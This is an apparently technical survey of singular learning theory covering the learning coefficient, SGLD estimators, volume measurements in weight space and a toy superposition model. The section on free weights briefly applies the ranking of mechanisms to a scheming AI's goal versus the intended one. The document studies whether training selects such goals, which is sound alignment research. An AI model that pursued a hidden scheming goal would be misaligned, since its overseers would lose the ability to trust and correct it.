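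They also give an example that doesn't involve a neural network. Suppose a program is a string of 40 bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first end marker. A program that takes ten bits, including the marker, accounts for one string in 2¹⁰, and one that takes 20 bits accounts for one in 2²⁰. Shorter programs are more common among random strings because they leave more bits unused, and those bits can be anything. If we instead listed each valid program once, with nothing after the marker, a random pick from the list would be equally likely to select either program.

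The volume hypothesis holds that training finds solutions that generalise mainly because they fill more of the low-loss part of weight space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a consequence of the way redundant parameters favour simple functions.

The theorem is of limited use for ranking mechanisms. It covers only errors on data like the training data. Counting and nesting agree on all such strings, so both have an error rate of zero and the theorem cannot distinguish them. It also gives only a minimum for the teacher's share of weight space, and two minimums are not enough to calculate the ratio between two mechanisms' shares. No one knows how narrow a teacher can be for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their bound would need a teacher with about 159,000 parameters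 and a twentieth of the channels, but they cannot check whether such a teacher exists.

### Programs that tolerate errors

In the Turing machines of Murfet and Troiani, where the weights are probabilities of misreading the machine's code, error correction can lower λ. Suppose a machine still gives the right output after any C misreadings. A wrong output then takes at least C + 1 of them, so for small error probabilities the chance of failure contains no powers below C + 1. The loss behaves like the square of that chance, and its lowest power is at least 2(C + 1). Murfet and Troiani deduce that

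λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)),

where d is the number of error probabilities that can vary. Without error correction the limit is d/2, and correcting any single error halves it. The flat loss u⁴ has a low λ for the same reason.

The bound covers only a chosen set of errors, because no machine can correct an error in its last step. The error-correcting code can also fail. Murfet and Troiani therefore do not claim that adding error correction always lowers the λ of the full machine.

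One worked example uses a small machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if the string contains an A. The machine runs for two steps on six short strings, and the example covers 30 possible misreadings. Of these, 24 never change the output on their own, often because they affect instructions that the machine doesn't reach. If only those 24 can occur, λ is at most 6 rather than 12. The other six partly duplicate each other's effects, so the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions.

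If a machine's code branches to handle two kinds of input with separate instructions, its output on any input depends on only one set of instructions, so the mixed second derivatives of the loss between the two sets are zero. This alone does not lower the learning coefficient λ. For example, the loss u² + v² has no mixed terms, but it has the highest λ possible with two parameters.

All these results depend on the universal machine that runs the code. Murfet and Troiani give the example of a machine with a built-in table of answers for part of a program, which would hide that part's structure. So λ depends on both the algorithm and the system that runs it, much as a mechanism's share of weight space depends on the architecture.

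### Free weights that cancel or find another use

Much of the freedom in a large network doesn't affect the ranking, because it is there whichever mechanism the network uses. Every attention head has its 4,096 free directions, and every ReLU unit can be rescaled. In the first example, adding a million free weights to the network would leave the ratio at 16¹⁰. The ranking depends only on how much the freedom differs between the two mechanisms, and the same would be true when comparing a schemer's goal with the intended one.

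Spare weights may not stay free, either. Bushnaq and colleagues note that neurons tend to fire on many unrelated inputs. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A network with that much left to learn could use ten spare weights to fit something else. Leaving them free multiplies the volume by 16¹⁰, which lowers the free energy by 27.7. With a million training examples, using them lowers the free energy by more than that if it reduces the loss by just 0.00003. The simpler mechanism would still have an advantage, but from lower loss instead of greater volume.

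In Hebbar's early experiments on networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, neither the number of free directions nor the complexity of the circuit did much to predict which solution training would find. In later tests on very small datasets, networks with more spare parameters were less likely to reach the unusually flat solutions. Hebbar guessed that less flat solutions had become more plentiful. If so, the constant c, which includes the number of copies, outweighed the difference in λ.

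## How are the volume and learning coefficient of a region estimated?

Researchers estimate how degenerate a region is by slightly disturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. The loss rises less in a more degenerate region. They rely on this estimate because, for most trained networks, nobody can work out by hand how many directions in weight space are free.

Under the posterior, the average excess loss in a region is about λ/n, so multiplying that excess by n gives an estimate of λ. The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses this idea:

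λ̂ = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

Here w* is the trained setting, and E is an average over settings w drawn from the distribution

density of w ∝ exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²).

This differs from the ordinary posterior in two ways. First, the inverse temperature β weakens the influence of the data. It is normally 1/ln n, so a million examples count as about 72,000. Watanabe proved that with this choice the estimate becomes unbiased as n grows, under the theory's usual conditions. Second, the localisation strength γ keeps the samples near w*. Watanabe's proof does not cover localisation, but Lau and colleagues conjecture that for suitable values of γ the limit is still λ.

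To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at w = w* and record the loss there.
2. Draw a small batch of training examples, record its loss at the current w, and compute the gradient g of that loss.
3. Add (ε/2)·[γ(w* − w) − nβ·g] to w, along with random noise of variance ε for each weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. Discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

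Each repetition costs about as much as one step of ordinary training.

According to Lau and colleagues, the step size ε matters most. If it is too small, the chain of samples ends before it has spread out and λ̂ is too low, while if it is too large, numerical errors inflate λ̂ or make the chain diverge. The chain also has to run until the recorded loss stops rising, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. If γ is too small, the chain can slide to settings with a lower loss than w*, which can make λ̂ negative, and if γ is too large, the tether outweighs the loss. In difficult cases, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and using smaller steps in a longer chain.

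### How the settings change the answer

A quadratic loss shows what these settings do. Let the loss be ½(μ₁x₁² + μ₂x₂² + …), where each μ is the curvature in one direction. Write τ for nβ and r for 1/√γ, the radius that the tether allows. Each xᵢ then has variance r²/(1 + τr²μᵢ), so

λ̂ = ½ · Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ).

A direction contributes almost ½ if τr²μ is far above 1, and almost nothing if it is far below 1. With curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the true λ is 1.5, but the estimate can be much lower:

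| τ | r | From μ = 1 | From μ = 0.01 | From μ = 0.0001 | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 1.45 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 1.45 |

Only the product τr² matters, so making the radius ten times larger has the same effect as making τ a hundred times larger.

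The settings can reverse a ranking. Suppose region A has six directions with curvature 1, and region B has ten with curvature 0.001. Their true coefficients are 3 and 5. With τr² = 100,000, the estimates are 3.00 and 4.95. With τr² = 100, they are 2.97 and 0.45, so B appears far more degenerate. Both pairs of estimates are valid, because B's directions are almost unconstrained at the coarser scale (τr² = 100).

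A direction contributes half its maximum when its curvature is γ/(nβ), and this threshold varies widely between studies. In Lau and colleagues' tests with a million examples and γ = 1, it was about 0.000014. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling for a related measurement on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, with nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, which gives a threshold of 167. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses nβ = 1.77 throughout but a different γ for each kind of component, so the threshold is about 0.007 for a single attention head and 0.06 for the full model. It also averages over every update, including the early ones that Lau and colleagues advise discarding. The thresholds are not directly comparable because the losses and weights in these studies are on different scales, but estimates made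 with different settings still don't belong in one ranking. When Lau and colleagues compared image classifiers trained in different ways, they fixed the sampler settings once for each set of comparisons.

### Tests where the true value is known

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with nothing nonlinear in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its minima are degenerate. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient in 2024. Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 such networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and estimated their learning coefficients. The estimates were close to the values from Aoyagi's formula at every size, even when the estimation started from weights found by SGD instead of a known perfect solution.

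However, Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among perfect solutions, and the solution being tested might have had a higher one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem by calculating the exact λ at each chain's starting point. The best of the five samplers they compared was a version of SGLD that uses RMSProp to adapt the step size separately for each weight. Plain SGLD could also be accurate on average, but only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged.

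The errors depended on how degenerate the starting point was. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions and was accurate at more typical ones. The RMSProp version overestimated λ at the typical solutions. Within one network, either error would tend to exaggerate the difference between a degenerate solution and a typical one, which wouldn't reverse their order. Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often the estimates put pairs of networks in the right order, and the adaptive samplers did better over a wider range of step sizes. But those pairs included networks of different shapes and sizes, and ranking two mechanisms inside one architecture could require distinguishing much smaller differences.

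No theorem explains why the sampling works as well as it does. Existing guarantees for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss can grow, and deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption.

For nonlinear networks the evidence is weaker. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) used a small ReLU network to compare SGLD with a slower, more exact sampler that uses the whole training set at every step. The two samplers' estimates agreed almost perfectly for training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This supports the accuracy of SGLD's sampling, but both methods used the same formula for λ̂, so the test couldn't show that the formula gives the true λ. Kurumadani notes that general formulas for the true λ are largely unknown even for networks with three layers.

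Furman and Lau also rescaled adjacent ReLU layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which should leave λ unchanged. The estimate λ̂ stayed constant, but only because they adjusted the sampler's steps by hand, using the known scaling factor.

### Coefficients for one component or one kind of data

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt the estimator to study parts of a network. For a weight-refined coefficient, they let SGLD move only the weights inside one component, such as an attention head, and freeze the rest. For a data-refined coefficient, they compute the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. They also combine the two to study how much one head matters for code.

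Wang and colleagues tried this on a small language model with two layers of attention heads. In the second layer, heads with low weight-refined coefficients tended to follow simple rules. One such rule, induction, is to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Heads with high coefficients had memorised more short sequences of words. Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. When they disabled each head in turn, they found that the head with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

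A head's weight-refined learning coefficient is not its share of the network's learning coefficient λ, because the coefficients of the parts do not have to add up to that of the whole. For the loss (uv − 1)² at u = v = 1, λ is 1/2 for the two parameters together and 1/2 for each with the other frozen. For u²v² at the origin, λ is 1/2 for the pair but 0 for each parameter with the other frozen at zero.

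Changing the data can also break the estimator's assumption that w* is a minimum of the loss, because a network trained on general text need not be at a minimum for code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify this assumption even on the original data. They do not guarantee that the estimates are accurate for transformers, but they have some confidence in the order of the estimates.

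### Measuring volume along straight lines

None of these estimates includes the constant c, so ranking regions by volume requires a different measurement. In 2020 Huang and colleagues proposed one that needs no long chains. Starting from the trained weights, they choose a random direction and find the distance R at which the loss first exceeds a cutoff. For a network with N weights, the region's volume is the average of R^N over all directions, times the volume of a ball of radius 1.

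In practice this estimate is far too low. Suppose a region with 1,000 weights is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10. But a random direction has components along all the axes, and the narrow ones limit how far a line can extend, so nearly every line ends at a distance of about 1.4. The estimate is therefore too low by about 850 orders of magnitude.

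The average over all possible directions would still be correct, but almost all of the volume comes from a few extremely rare directions along the long axes. A sample of a hundred or a thousand directions will almost certainly miss them and underestimate the volume. A large overestimate is unlikely, because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. The older estimates are therefore best read as lower bounds.

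Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, raise this bound with importance sampling, which chooses flat directions more often and then corrects for having done so. The correction leaves the average unchanged, so a higher estimate is almost certainly a better one. To find the flat directions in a large network, they use the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam training algorithm keeps for each weight. On a network with 4,810 parameters, this helped a great deal, but using the full matrix of second derivatives surprisingly hardly helped.

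Their prior is the distribution from which training draws its initial weights. They also usually replace the loss with the KL divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities differ from those of the trained network. Their region contains only parameter settings that behave almost exactly like that network, so it excludes settings that fit the data equally well but make different predictions.

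Their main comparison involved two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one did worse on new images. Its estimated volume also ended up smaller, with or without importance sampling, even when they measured it only on the clean training data. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, around when its losses on the validation and poison images diverged.

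This comparison is close to the one needed to rank mechanisms, since the two networks behave alike on the training data. But both volume estimates are lower bounds, and their errors could differ. Without importance sampling, a single unusual direction determined most of the normal network's estimate.

Scherlis and Belrose also followed Pythia 31M, a small language model, through training. Its estimated volume dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly. By the end, the estimated probability of randomly drawing a network that behaves like it was about one in 10^360,000,000, or roughly 39 bits for each of its 31 million weights. That is more than the 32 bits needed to store a weight at standard precision, so either the true volume is considerably larger than the estimate, or training has moved many weights to values that are very improbable under the initial distribution.

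When they varied the cutoff, the volume of the Pythia region grew roughly as the cutoff to the power N/2, as it would with no degeneracy. They suggest that the KL divergence or the initial distribution causes this, but measuring along straight lines could also produce it. If only 100 of 1,000 weights affect a quadratic loss, the true exponent is 50. But along almost any random line, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so the distance R to the cutoff grows as the square root of the cutoff, and R^1000 grows as the cutoff to the power 500. The observed growth is therefore weak evidence that the region isn't degenerate.

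Scherlis and Belrose propose, for future work, a slower alternative that calculates volume from SGLD. The method, called thermodynamic integration, runs the sampler at many values of τ and integrates λ̂ over ln τ to get the free energy relative to the minimum loss. For the quadratic regions A and B above, with τr² = 100,000, this gives 34.5 for A and 23.1 for B. If their minimum losses are equal, B has about 95,000 times the posterior weight of A, even though A has the lower λ. So λ̂ measured at many values of τ can rank two regions correctly at a given amount of data when a single λ̂ would not.

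### Newer estimators

Several estimators from 2025 and 2026 are designed to reduce the noise in λ̂ or avoid its dependence on w*. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) replaces the baseline L_n(w*) with the training loss of the posterior's averaged predictions. On a simple statistical model with a true λ of 0.75, this method's estimates had a variance of 0.004, compared with 0.017 for an earlier method by Toru Imai, but their average error was larger, at 0.008 compared with 0.004. Takio and Suzuki did not test the method on neural networks.

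Imai's method uses the variance of the loss during sampling instead of its average, so it needs no baseline, which is useful partway through training, when w* is not at a minimum. But if researchers measure the loss on small batches, differences between the batches add to the variance. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) measures this extra variance by evaluating several batches at the same parameters, then subtracts it. For the loss u², where λ is 1/2, the uncorrected method estimated λ as 6.8 and the corrected method as 0.58.

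Cai then tracked five small networks as they learned to recognise handwritten digits. At epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the training data), batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected estimate. The corrected estimate was lowest around then and had risen by 28% to 39% by epoch 100, while the uncorrected estimate kept falling.

The corrected estimate still depends on the tether. On a slope with no curvature, the variance method gives a positive number and the usual method gives its negative, and both grow in magnitude with the radius. After one epoch, Cai's two estimates were 1,385 and −3,161. Even at epoch 100 they were 228 and 373, although the two methods should agree in the limit. Some disagreement is expected even at a perfect quadratic minimum, because the variance method squares each fraction τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ) and so gives nearly flat directions less weight. A gap this large would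 matter if the coefficients of two mechanisms being compared came from different methods.

Researchers have also changed the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the RMSProp version of SGLD also gave steadier estimates for attention heads in a small language model. When the step size was too large, it failed obviously, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong answer. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) likewise found the RMSProp version better when tuning samplers on deep linear networks. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy physical equations, uses the No-U-Turn sampler, which sets its trajectory lengths automatically.

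### Parts of a region that the samples miss

All of these methods start from one trained network and explore nearby parameters, so they normally leave out the copies of the network made by reordering its neurons. Leaving them out affects the volume but not λ.

A straight line can also miss parts of the same valley. For the loss (uv − 1)², the curve uv = 1 joins the zero-loss points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but halfway along the straight line between them the loss is about 4. The line method therefore leaves out the second point when it starts from the first. It would miss different shares of the volume for two mechanisms whose valleys bend by different amounts.

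SGLD can follow a curved region only a short distance. In a completely flat direction, noise of variance ε per step moves a weight by about √(Tε) after T steps. For the largest deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues used 50,000 steps with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, which gives a distance of about 0.03. The term that pulls the chain toward its starting point would have allowed a distance of about 1, so the limit came from the length of the chain. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard it as a central open question what determines the area a chain covers.

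A chain that stays close to w* can also give the wrong λ for the region. For example, the loss u²v⁴ is zero on both axes, and the region as a whole has λ = 1/4. If training ends on the axis u = 0, away from the origin, the loss nearby rises like u², and a short chain would give 1/2.

Starting from many trained networks would cover more of the region, but only the parts that training tends to reach. If training favours some parts, the sample will already reflect the preference that the volume was supposed to predict. Density-of-states sampling, which Pakman and colleagues use on networks with binary weights, avoids this by searching all of weight space.

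## Can the estimates be trusted in large language models?

Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of any large language model, so researchers can check an estimate only indirectly. Urdshals and colleagues did this with compression. If a network has a low λ, its weights have a lot of room to move, so coarse rounding should do little damage. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A year later, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that SGLD usually moves the weights of one of these models, Pythia-1B, far enough to change what the network does.

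### Learning coefficients and rounded weights

The case for a link with compression starts from a theorem about two-part codes. A sender and a receiver share a network architecture. The sender first names one model from an agreed list, then sends the data in a code based on that model's probabilities. Naming a model takes −ln V nats, where V is the share of weight space that gives nearly the same predictions, so models with more volume have shorter names. The redundancy is the extra length compared with a code based on the true distribution. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some code of this kind has a redundancy of

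λ·ln n − (m−1)·ln ln n + a bounded remainder.

The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

A less formal argument connects λ to rounding. Suppose we round d weights to a grid with spacing h. This is safe if the whole grid cell around the trained network lies among the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The cell has a volume of h^d, and those settings have a volume of about ε^λ. Setting the two equal gives the number of bits per weight:

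b ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε).

But a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend outside the region where the loss is within tolerance. For the loss (u + v)², with d = 2 and λ = 1/2, the formula allows a spacing of 0.1 for a tolerance of 0.0001. Rounding can then shift both weights by 0.05 in the same direction, which raises the loss to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The formula therefore gives at best a lower limit on the number of bits needed to guarantee the tolerance.

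Urdshals and colleagues rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values. For checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training, they found the smallest set that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats per token. Within each model, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated λ. The linear fits, which left out some checkpoints, had an R² of at least 0.98. Other loss tolerances gave curves of a similar shape. Low-rank approximations of the weight matrices showed the same general trend, except that it levelled off late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads gave curves too erratic to compare with λ.

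The fits are weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 suggests, because both quantities rise during training. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the number of values against the training step instead of against λ, the curves looked much the same. Each line also follows one network as it improves. To rank mechanisms, we would need to compare networks with the same loss, which these experiments did not do.

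### Estimates in the hundreds

The estimates of λ were in the hundreds for models with anywhere from millions to billions of parameters. The largest possible value is half the number of parameters, so an estimate of 300, for example, would mean that nearly all directions in weight space are free:

| Parameters | Largest possible λ | Parameters per unit of λ, if λ = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 7 million | 47,000 |
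| 1 billion | 500 million | 3.3 million |
| 6.9 billion | 3.45 billion | 23 million |

Urdshals and colleagues themselves describe such values as unrealistic. With λ = 300 and a billion tokens of text, the term λ·ln n is about 6,200 nats, or roughly one kilobyte. Language models memorise far more text than that, so either λ is much higher or the constant term accounts for nearly all of the description length.

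An estimate above d/2 must be wrong, and Hitchcock and Hoogland treat such values as a sign that the sampler's step size is too large. There is no equally simple warning for an estimate that is far too low.

The values may be so low because of how the estimator works. It multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ, which Urdshals and colleagues set to 30. An estimate of 100 therefore means that the sampled networks had a loss 3.3 nats higher than the trained network, so they typically gave the right token about 1/28 of the probability that the trained network gave it. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, so a network that guessed uniformly would have a loss of 10.8 nats. An estimate above about 325 would require the sampled networks to do worse than uniform guessing. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which may be why models of such different sizes all have estimates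 in the hundreds.

### Half a nat of tolerance

The tolerance of 0.5 in the rounding tests is stricter than this, but still too coarse to separate rival mechanisms. A rise of 0.5 nats in the loss multiplies the typical probability of the right token by 0.61. Suppose a mechanism matters for 1% of tokens, and removing it raises the loss by 5 nats on each. The average loss then rises by 0.05, so a network could do without ten such mechanisms and still be within the tolerance. Two mechanisms that fit the training data equally well are even harder to separate. The test would treat both as one region if the loss never rises by 0.5 on some path between them.

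The tolerance that matters for the posterior is about λ/n, which is one millionth of a nat when λ is 1,000 and n is a billion tokens. The formula for bits per weight also comes from a law for small ε, and ε = 0.5 is not small. At ε = 1, the formula would allow zero bits per weight.

### Samples that leave the region

Ji and colleagues limit how much a sampled network may differ from the trained one. Its predictions may differ by a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats, its loss by at most 0.1 nats and its accuracy by at most two percentage points. No weight matrix may move by more than half its typical weight size. The test task is to predict closing brackets in nested strings with four bracket types.

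They ran plain SGLD on the full model and on five of its components, at four checkpoints, with two chains each. The settings below with γ = 100 come from a standard software library and use nβ = 636. The trained model's loss on closing brackets was 1.38.

| Tether strength γ | Step size | Movement, relative to typical weight size | Chains ending within the limits | Full model's loss on closing brackets |
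|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Noise caused nearly all of the movement. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, 160 steps of noise move each weight by about 0.04, roughly three times its typical size. The gradient also slowly fitted the network to the small set of test strings. This fitting lowered the loss in the first row below the trained model's. It also made most of the estimates of λ at these settings negative, with a median of −172 at the smaller step size, although a true learning coefficient can't be negative.

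Tightening the tether does not solve the problem. Keeping the weights within about 5% of their typical size requires a γ of about 700,000. At that strength the gradient of the loss hardly affects the chain, so the samples reflect the tether instead of the shape of the region.

Urdshals and colleagues used the RMSProp version of SGLD, so their chains may not have moved as far as these chains did. But their estimates in the hundreds at nβ = 30 still imply large rises in loss.

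Once the samples leave the region, the estimate can rise during training simply because the trained network's loss falls. If sampling always ruins the network to the same degree, the rise in loss is a fixed bad loss minus the trained network's loss, so it grows as the network improves. Ji and colleagues tested this explanation on a separate set of full-model estimates covering 154 checkpoints and two bracket tasks. A constant bad loss accounted for 86% of the variation on one task and 92% on the other, but only 18% and 49% from step 2,000 onwards. Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from that later period, so this effect probably explains only part of their trend.

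### A count that keeps rising

To stay inside the region, Ji and colleagues sampled small random changes to one component at a time and discarded any that broke the limits. For the smaller changes the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so they could calculate the estimate from the curvatures, as in the earlier quadratic examples. The estimate is half the number of directions with curvature above about 1/(τr²), where τ is nβ and r is the radius of the changes. Suppose a component had a curvature of 0.01 in 1,000 directions and no curvature in any other. The estimate would stay close to 500 for every τr² above 10,000, and the component's λ would be 500.

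Ji and colleagues computed the curvatures for all 144 components of Pythia-1B (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks, or MLPs) and found no such gap between constrained and free directions. The typical count grew nearly 900-fold as τr² rose from 10⁴ to 10⁸. It roughly quadrupled with each of the first two tenfold increases, then grew by factors of 6.7 and 8.4. No single power ε^λ describes how the volume shrinks over this range, because the exponent keeps rising as the tolerance tightens.

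The count must level off eventually, since a head has only 2.1 million parameters and its λ cannot exceed half of that. But there may never be enough data to reach that point. With a billion bracket predictions and a prior about as wide as the weights, τr² would be about 10⁹. The measured range ended just below this value, and the count was growing fastest there.

Smaller networks show a similar dependence on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a test that varied only these settings for one trained model. The estimated λ had a log-linear relationship with γ at each of several step sizes.

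### Comparison with ablation

Ji and colleagues also checked whether components with higher estimates matter more to the network. They switched off (ablated) each component in turn and measured how much the predictions changed. On the synthetic brackets, the rank correlation between the estimate and the effect of ablation was 0.64. On brackets in natural text it was only 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was −0.18. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one.

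A low correlation does not prove that the estimates are wrong, because importance and λ are different things. If a component multiplies its input by a single weight, λ is 1/2 whether removing the component changes the output a little or a lot.

Changing the units is a more serious problem for a ranking. The correlations above come from perturbing each weight in proportion to the typical weight size in its matrix. When Ji and colleagues instead perturbed every weight by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The two sets of estimates also ranked the components differently, with a rank correlation of 0.72 on the synthetic task. An estimate at a finite scale depends on the choice of units, even though the true λ does not.

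The scale also affects which components seem to matter. In these comparisons τr² was only 10, and the estimate was almost proportional to the sum of the curvatures, so it measured steepness more than the number of constrained directions. Across the 26 components of the bracket circuit, changes in this sum during training had a median correlation of 0.56 with changes in the effect of ablation, compared with 0.09 for changes in the number of constrained directions at τr² = 10⁶. These components seem to have become more important mainly because directions that were already constrained got steeper.

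A mechanism usually involves several components, and their separate estimates don't add up to the joint estimate. Ji and colleagues estimated a joint coefficient of 3.90 for the eight heads in the first layer, 5.8% below the 4.14 obtained by summing their separate estimates. Overlap between the heads explains the gap. The gap was bound to be small at τr² = 10, because sums of curvatures always add exactly, but it could be much larger at the finer tolerances that matter for the posterior.

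### The error in a comparison

Random error is the smaller problem. The standard error of the joint estimate for the eight heads was about 0.4%, and repeated calculations of the count at τr² = 10⁶ typically varied by 1.4%. Doubling or halving the radius or the inverse temperature barely changed the order of 18 test components, with rank correlations of at least 0.975. With fixed settings, researchers could probably get the same ranking of two mechanisms each time.

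Even a small percentage error in λ matters when λ is large. Suppose two mechanisms each have a λ of about 300 and the training set contains a billion tokens. A 1% error in one coefficient is an error of 3, which changes the log-odds by 3 × ln(10⁹), or about 62, and the odds by a factor of about 10²⁷. The comparison would be useful only if the two estimates shared most of their errors.

The larger uncertainty comes from the scale. A mechanism's region may well have a single λ in the limit of zero tolerance, but no measurement in a large language model has reached that limit. Researchers can currently measure only a coefficient that depends on the tolerance and the units. In Pythia-1B, getting τr² wrong by a factor of ten changes the count by a factor of four or more, so a single number without its scale has an error at least that large.

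Scherlis and Belrose propose thermodynamic integration, which combines estimates over the whole range of τ up to the value set by the amount of data, so it would not rely on a single scale. But it would also combine the errors at every scale. Neither Urdshals and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues used this method to compare rival mechanisms.

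## Which solution wins when one is simpler and the other more accurate?

If one region of weight space has a lower λ and another has a lower loss, the log-odds formula gives a higher posterior probability to the simpler region on small datasets and to the more accurate one on large datasets. Researchers call this shift "internal model selection". The cleanest test uses a network with only 18 parameters, where λ can be worked out by hand. Experiments with a transformer and a reinforcement learning agent show a similar pattern during training, but they rely on estimates of λ and are harder to interpret.

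### Five arrows or six

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained to compress six numbers into two and then recover them. Each input has one non-zero entry, in a random position and with a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the input by a 2×6 matrix W, then by the transpose of W to get back to six numbers, adds a bias to each and replaces negative results with zero. The loss is the average squared difference between output and input.

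The six columns of W are arrows in the plane, one for each feature. When feature j has the value x, output i is x times the dot product of arrows i and j, plus a bias, or zero if that is negative. Arrows at right angles don't interfere, but a plane only has room for four arrows spaced at right angles. With five or six, each feature leaks into its neighbours' outputs, and the network needs negative biases to suppress the leaks.

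Some of the solutions are regular polygons. In the 5-gon, five arrows of length 1.17 point to the corners of a pentagon, each with a bias of −0.28, and the sixth feature is not represented. A feature with value x gives 1.37x − 0.28 at its own output and 0.42x − 0.28 at each neighbour's, so the neighbours stay at zero unless x is above two thirds. The 6-gon represents all six features with arrows of length 1.32, but because the arrows are closer together, it needs biases of −0.62 and outputs nothing for values below 0.35. A third solution, the 5⁺-gon, is a pentagon that always outputs 1/12 for the sixth feature, which is the feature's average value because it is non-zero one time in six and then averages a half.

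| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Most of the 5-gon's loss comes from the sixth feature, which it ignores. That feature is active one time in six, and the average of x² when it is active is 1/3, so ignoring it adds 0.0556 to the loss. Outputting the feature's average value, 1/12, instead of zero lowers the loss by (1/12)², or 0.0069, which is the difference between the first two rows.

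At these solutions, λ is half the number of constrained directions. The network has 12 weights and six biases, and rotating all the arrows together never changes the output, so at most 17 directions are constrained. The 6-gon constrains all 17, so its λ is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can vary a little without affecting the output, so only 14 directions are constrained and λ is 7. Representing the sixth feature fixes those three parameters, which adds 1.5 to λ. The 5⁺-gon also fixes them, because its sixth arrow must have zero length and the bias must be exactly 1/12, so it has the same λ as the 6-gon although it does much less with the sixth feature.

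With n examples, the 5-gon gains 1.5·ln n from its lower λ, and the 6-gon gains 0.02055·n from its lower loss. The two gains are equal at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included the prior, a standard bell curve for each parameter. The 6-gon's longer arrows and larger biases put it further from zero, where the prior density is about 16 times lower than at the 5-gon. This adds 2.75 to the 5-gon's advantage and moves the predicted crossover to 601 examples.

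An experiment tested the prediction by sampling the posterior for ten random datasets of each size and sorting the samples by number of corners. The most common shape changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 examples. At 500 examples, the formula with only loss and λ would have predicted the wrong polygon.

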